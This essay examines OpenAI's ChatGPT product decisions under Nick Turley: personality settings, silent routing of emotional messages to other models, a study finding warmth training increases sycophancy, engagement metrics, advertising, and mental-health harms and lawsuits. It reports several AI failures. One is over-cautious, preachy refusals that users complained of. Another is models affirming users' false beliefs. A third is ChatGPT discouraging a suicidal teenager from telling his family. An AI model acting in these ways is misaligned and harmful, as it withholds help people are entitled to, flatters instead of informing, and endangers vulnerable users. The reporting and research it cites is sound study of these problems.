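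OpenAI expanded users' options on 12 November 2025, when it offered eight presets alongside GPT-5.1: Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy. On 19 December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, so a user could ask for a warm assistant that never uses emojis. These choices also applied to existing conversations.

But OpenAI still decides which personalities users can choose from. On 17 March 2026 it announced that it was dropping the Nerdy style to simplify the options and improve responses, and that it would move everyone who had chosen it to the default personality.

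Turley had told Heath to expect changes to how GPT-5 felt over the following weeks and months. OpenAI's release notes list at least five changes to the default tone between November and March:

| Date | Intended change in tone |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant is more conversational and adapts better to context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant is more measured and grounded |
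| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, GPT-5.2 was ChatGPT's main model, and the company acknowledged that users had objected to unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, was a response to these complaints. OpenAI said it directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

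These descriptions of OpenAI's aims are its own, and they don't show how much the models' answers changed. They support Turley's view that no single personality will suit everyone, since the company kept adjusting the default and finding something else to fix. The adjustments affected everyone who used the default model, including people who had been happy with the previous version.

### Moving sensitive messages to another model

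In September 2025, OpenAI limited the choice of model it had just given back to users. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered them.

Turley said in a statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on 28 September, that OpenAI had begun testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touches on sensitive and emotional topics, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The system decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. Turley compared this to how ChatGPT already sent hard questions to reasoning models, and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

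The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", while Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic. That could include someone who is sad about a breakup but not in any danger.

Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many subscribers were angry because they couldn't turn off model switching and found it hard to tell when a switch had happened. One user he quotes argued that adults deserve to choose the model that fits their "risk tolerance", and called the menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching TV with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. Another user, in the forum post *Complaints about secretly switching models*, was willing to accept GPT-5 but wanted to know which model was answering.

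OpenAI has a reasonable case for not making the system optional. People in a crisis may be the least likely to choose a more careful model, and those most attached to GPT-4o might be the first to turn the safeguard off. But this argument is much stronger for acute distress than for emotional conversations in general.

It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT didn't show the switch by default. Users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask about it. Turley had said in July he disliked secret instructions that steer a model, and told Heath in August that people should be able to select their favorite model. A small label on each rerouted message would have been more consistent with both statements. The label might make some distressed users feel singled out, but OpenAI could have tested that.

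In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. It also said it was working toward a version of ChatGPT for adults, based on the principle of "treating adults like adults". Separating adults from children partly answers the complaint about parental controls, though adults can also be in distress.

### Can a model be warmer without being more sycophantic?

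Turley promised to bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5, which he also praised for being much less sycophantic. A company can achieve both only if it can change a model's manner without changing what the model tells people.

The most direct test is in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (Nature, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used the rewritten answers to train four open models, which anyone can download and modify, and a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

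The original and warmer models answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warmer models made more mistakes in all four areas. The gap was largest for medicine, at 8.6 percentage points, and averaged 7.43 points overall, or roughly seven more wrong answers per hundred questions. The increases given in the paper's abstract are much higher, at 10 to 30 points.

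The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, which matters for a chatbot people confide in. It also widened when the user stated a false belief along with the question, such as that the capital of France was London. In those cases the warmer models made 11 points more errors than the originals, so the training made them more sycophantic as well as less accurate.

To check whether any extra training of this kind might damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Four of the five warmer models kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and math, so a company that relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

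The study doesn't show that ChatGPT became less accurate when OpenAI made it warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models only to imitate warm answers, and they say other ways of making a model warm may not have the same effect. A company can instead reward warmth and accuracy together. The researchers also didn't test GPT-5.1 or any later model, and their questions had clear right answers, unlike most requests for personal advice.

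In one of their smaller experiments, which may be closer to ChatGPT's warmth control, they instructed three of the models to be warmer instead of retraining them. Accuracy still tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2's default personality through its system prompt in January 2026, so if the warmth control works similarly, this weaker effect is the more relevant one.

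That would still be a problem for leaving the choice to users. The Model Spec separates tone from truthfulness, but someone who turns up the warmth for a friendlier tone may also get a model that is less likely to correct their mistakes. OpenAI could test for this by running its sycophancy tests at each warmth setting and publish the scores so that users know what they are choosing.

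## Is ChatGPT built to hold attention, and what does it owe people who depend on it?

A warm chatbot may also be hard to stop using. Turley responds that OpenAI has no reason to keep people talking. He argues this most fully in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a blog post from 4 August. OpenAI published it under the company's name, but Turley told Lenny's Podcast two days later that he had written it.

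The argument is that ChatGPT should help people with their own goals, including long-term ones, and then let them get back to their lives. So OpenAI cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent.

If that's the aim, a short visit can be a success. Someone who wants to understand a lab result before seeing their doctor gains little from a second hour of chatting. ChatGPT's agent can also book the appointment while the user does something else.

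ChatGPT is free, and people who like it can subscribe for a flat monthly fee, so someone who chats for ten hours pays the same as someone who chats for one. Turley told Heath in August 2025 that there was "no other angle there". He contrasted this with social media, where he feels business incentives conflict with the right thing to do.

Turley is right about flat subscriptions, and his case is stronger than he made it. Every answer uses computing power, so a subscriber who chats all day costs OpenAI more and pays nothing extra. But he doesn't expect that pricing to last. In a March 2026 interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), he compared an unlimited AI plan to an unlimited electricity plan, which "just doesn't make sense". If OpenAI charged by use, heavier use would bring in more money, and this part of his argument would no longer hold.

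### Coming back and staying on

Turley wants people to come back to ChatGPT. When the BG2Pod host asked him to divide 100 points among its metrics, he put them all on long-term retention. He reasoned that if enough people return after three months, ChatGPT must be solving their problems.

Two invented users show how this differs from maximizing time. Over 90 days, Ana uses ChatGPT on eight days, for ten minutes each time, to do her taxes and plan a trip. Ben talks to it about his life for two hours every night.

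| Measure | Ana | Ben | Ben compared with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a user after three months | Yes | Yes | Counts the same |
| Days of use | 8 | 90 | About 11 times as many |
| Time spent | 1 hour 20 minutes | 180 hours | 135 times as much |

Turley's distinction between maximizing time spent and maximizing three-month retention is real, because only the first gives a company a reason to prefer users like Ben to users like Ana.

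But retention doesn't show why people come back. Ben still counts as a success if his nightly chats are crowding out his friends. If depending on ChatGPT makes him less likely to quit, a company that optimizes retention will be rewarded for that dependence, whether or not anyone intended this. And if Ben's life improves and he stops using ChatGPT because he no longer needs it, he counts as a lost user.

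In practice, people who keep using ChatGPT seem to use it more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than when they started. Much of that may be useful work, and message counts don't measure time spent. Still, OpenAI can't treat retention as unrelated to how much people use the product.

Three-month retention also takes three months to measure, and a company that updates its model every few weeks needs a faster signal. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, and the sycophantic update did well on it. OpenAI's August post also treats daily returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and by that measure Ben counts for about eleven times as much as Ana.

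Turley helped introduce this way of measuring success. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why it mattered whether people used the product, since success until then had meant impressive demonstrations by the researchers. Usage does matter to a product team, and without these numbers OpenAI would also have known less about heavy use.

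### Code Orange

The evidence most awkward for Turley comes from October 2025, two months after he made his argument. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told them that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

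This doesn't show that OpenAI was maximizing time spent. The number of daily users can rise because new people sign up or the app crashes less. A 5 percent target is also fairly modest for a product that had been growing quickly.

But the deadline was less than three months away, too soon for three-month retention to show whether the new daily users were getting lasting value. The problem Turley identified was also partly about how the model came across to users. The obvious remedy is a more appealing model, which is what OpenAI thought it was releasing in April. In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again.

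OpenAI's next emergency fits Turley's account better. On 2 December the company declared a "code red" and put off several projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Turley told BG2Pod that the work covered reliability, speed, personalization and how it felt to talk to the model. He also said there was no single number OpenAI could optimize for. That view is sensible, though slightly at odds with putting all 100 points on one metric.

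### What advertising changes

On Lenny's Podcast, Turley quoted the saying "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." It's fair to judge a company by its incentives, and OpenAI's changed within six months.

In August 2025, only about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it. Turley told Heath that he didn't see the free users as a liability, since they might subscribe later, and that recent users were bringing in at least as much money as earlier ones. He praised the subscription model for being aligned with users, but he also said that OpenAI had originally introduced subscriptions to turn away demand when its servers couldn't cope.

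When Heath asked about ads, Turley wouldn't rule them out. He said people should get the best answer for them, with "no other stakeholder in the middle", and any ads would have to preserve both that and the incentive structure. He thought such ads would be "a novel concept" and that ChatGPT might not suit advertising. He was more interested in taking a cut when people bought something ChatGPT had recommended, provided the money didn't affect the recommendation. His biggest worry was that users wouldn't realize the recommendations were independent.

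OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test limited to logged-in adults in the United States on the free version or Go, the cheapest paid plan. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a grocery-delivery ad below an answer about recipes. OpenAI promised that ads wouldn't influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

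Turley defended the decision in March as a way to widen access. He told BG2Pod that people in many countries don't have credit cards or don't use them to pay for software, and that ads could give those people access to OpenAI's most advanced tools. He was proud that the company had agreed on principles before it started. He also said that the most common question about ads was how to run one, rather than how to turn them off. This shows interest from advertisers, but it doesn't show that users were comfortable with ads.

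The promise of independent answers matches Turley's first condition, but his condition about incentives is much harder to meet. Even if answers are unbiased, OpenAI has more chances to show ads when free users have more conversations, so for most users, extra time in the product can now earn the company money. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad format, illustrated with grocery ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

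Ads so far bring in little money per person. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August. That is about a dollar a year for each of more than a billion weekly users, while a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays $240. OpenAI still has far more to gain from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that user a few more ads. But the ad business is growing quickly, and by 21 October it had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

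Turley left ChatGPT in May, so most of that expansion happened under other people. His claim that there was "no other angle" was roughly true when he made it but no longer describes the product.

### The easy way out and the family test

Some people come to depend on ChatGPT whether or not OpenAI intends it. Turley called that kind of attachment a "side effect", but OpenAI had been warned about it.

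In 2020, two years before Turley joined OpenAI, its employees were already arguing about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to let people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

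Turley told Heath that it would be "the easy way out" for OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing people's personal problems. He wants ChatGPT to be a sparring partner for people who have nobody else to talk to, and told Lenny's Podcast that most tech companies run away from such uses once they get big enough. He has a point, because a refusal protects the company but may leave a lonely person with no help.

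But ChatGPT has many options between refusing and acting as someone's closest friend, and Turley's own example is one. If a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, he thinks ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of deciding for them. It can also point people who are struggling to outside help. A stricter version might keep encouraging the user to talk to someone they know, which wouldn't be the easy way out either.

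Turley's standard for success was whether OpenAI could "unequivocally endorse the product to a struggling family member", such as one who had just been through a breakup or felt lost in life. A similar test in the August post is whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

Heath pointed out that this sounded like a bar ChatGPT hadn't reached, although people were already using it that way. Turley replied that he didn't know if he could "confidently say that the bar hasn't been met", but admitted that the product had sometimes fallen short. That's a strange answer, because he had just said that the work would continue until OpenAI felt able to give the endorsement. The post is clearer: "Getting to an unequivocal 'yes' is our work." By its own test, OpenAI was offering ChatGPT to struggling people before it could recommend it to them without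 reservation. This might still be better than offering them nothing, but they ought to know that OpenAI couldn't yet fully recommend it.

The test encourages employees to think about one vulnerable person rather than an average user. But it has no pass mark, and the people who built the product judge the result. The answer also depends on the relative, since ChatGPT might be fine for a brother who has been dumped but dangerous for one who is becoming delusional.

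Turley cited two main measures. One was break reminders during long sessions. In its example, OpenAI uses a pop-up to ask whether "this is a good time for a break" and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company did not define a long session or provide evidence that the reminders shorten one. The reminders are also aimed at single sessions, so someone who confides in ChatGPT for half an hour every night and has stopped calling their friends might never see one.

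The other was advice from more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, pediatricians and general practitioners, who helped write scoring guides for long, complex conversations. This is probably the more useful measure, since OpenAI can use the guides to test every new model. OpenAI also said it was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and how people interact with computers.

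### What is known about heavy use

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the fall of 2024, with researchers at MIT. A new voice mode prompted the work, after outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their testing ended. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT every day.

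The researchers were surprised to find that voice mode made no difference. But the heaviest users fared worst on average, both mentally and socially. Their conversations were also more emotional, and sometimes included pet names or discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

These results don't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the studies, called them "correlations from a preliminary study" in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, and said that other researchers would need to replicate them. Platformer interprets the results to mean that lonely people are more likely to seek emotional bonds with chatbots. Loneliness and heavy use may also make each other worse. Whatever the cause, heavy use looks like a warning sign that OpenAI can easily measure, so the company has a reason to track time spent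 closely even if it doesn't want to increase it.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates, based on a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Estimates like these only include people whose messages show the problem, so they may miss someone who is very attached but mostly asks for recipes. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, since that range covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI was counting those who showed signs.

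The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. A list of cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

### Lawsuits and protections for teenagers

By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one filed in August by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended and gave him information about a method before he died in April.

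After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. Turley argues that OpenAI has no reason to prolong conversations, but if ChatGPT becomes less safe as a conversation goes on, OpenAI also needs a reason to end some of them.

Outside tests suggest that GPT-5 was an improvement but still fell short in the areas most relevant to dependence. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving advice for a particular condition. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab that worked on the earlier research also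 found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but said it still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for things like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs that users were in distress. By November, they were also searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive an alert if their child seemed to be planning to hurt themselves. The company also planned to check users' ages and give teenagers a more restrictive model, and began rolling out its age-estimation system in January 2026.

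The alert may be the most valuable of these changes for a teenager in Adam Raine's position, because it could reach the family even when the chatbot advises against telling them. It works only if OpenAI knows that the user is a child and recognizes the danger in time, possibly from hints spread across weeks of conversation.
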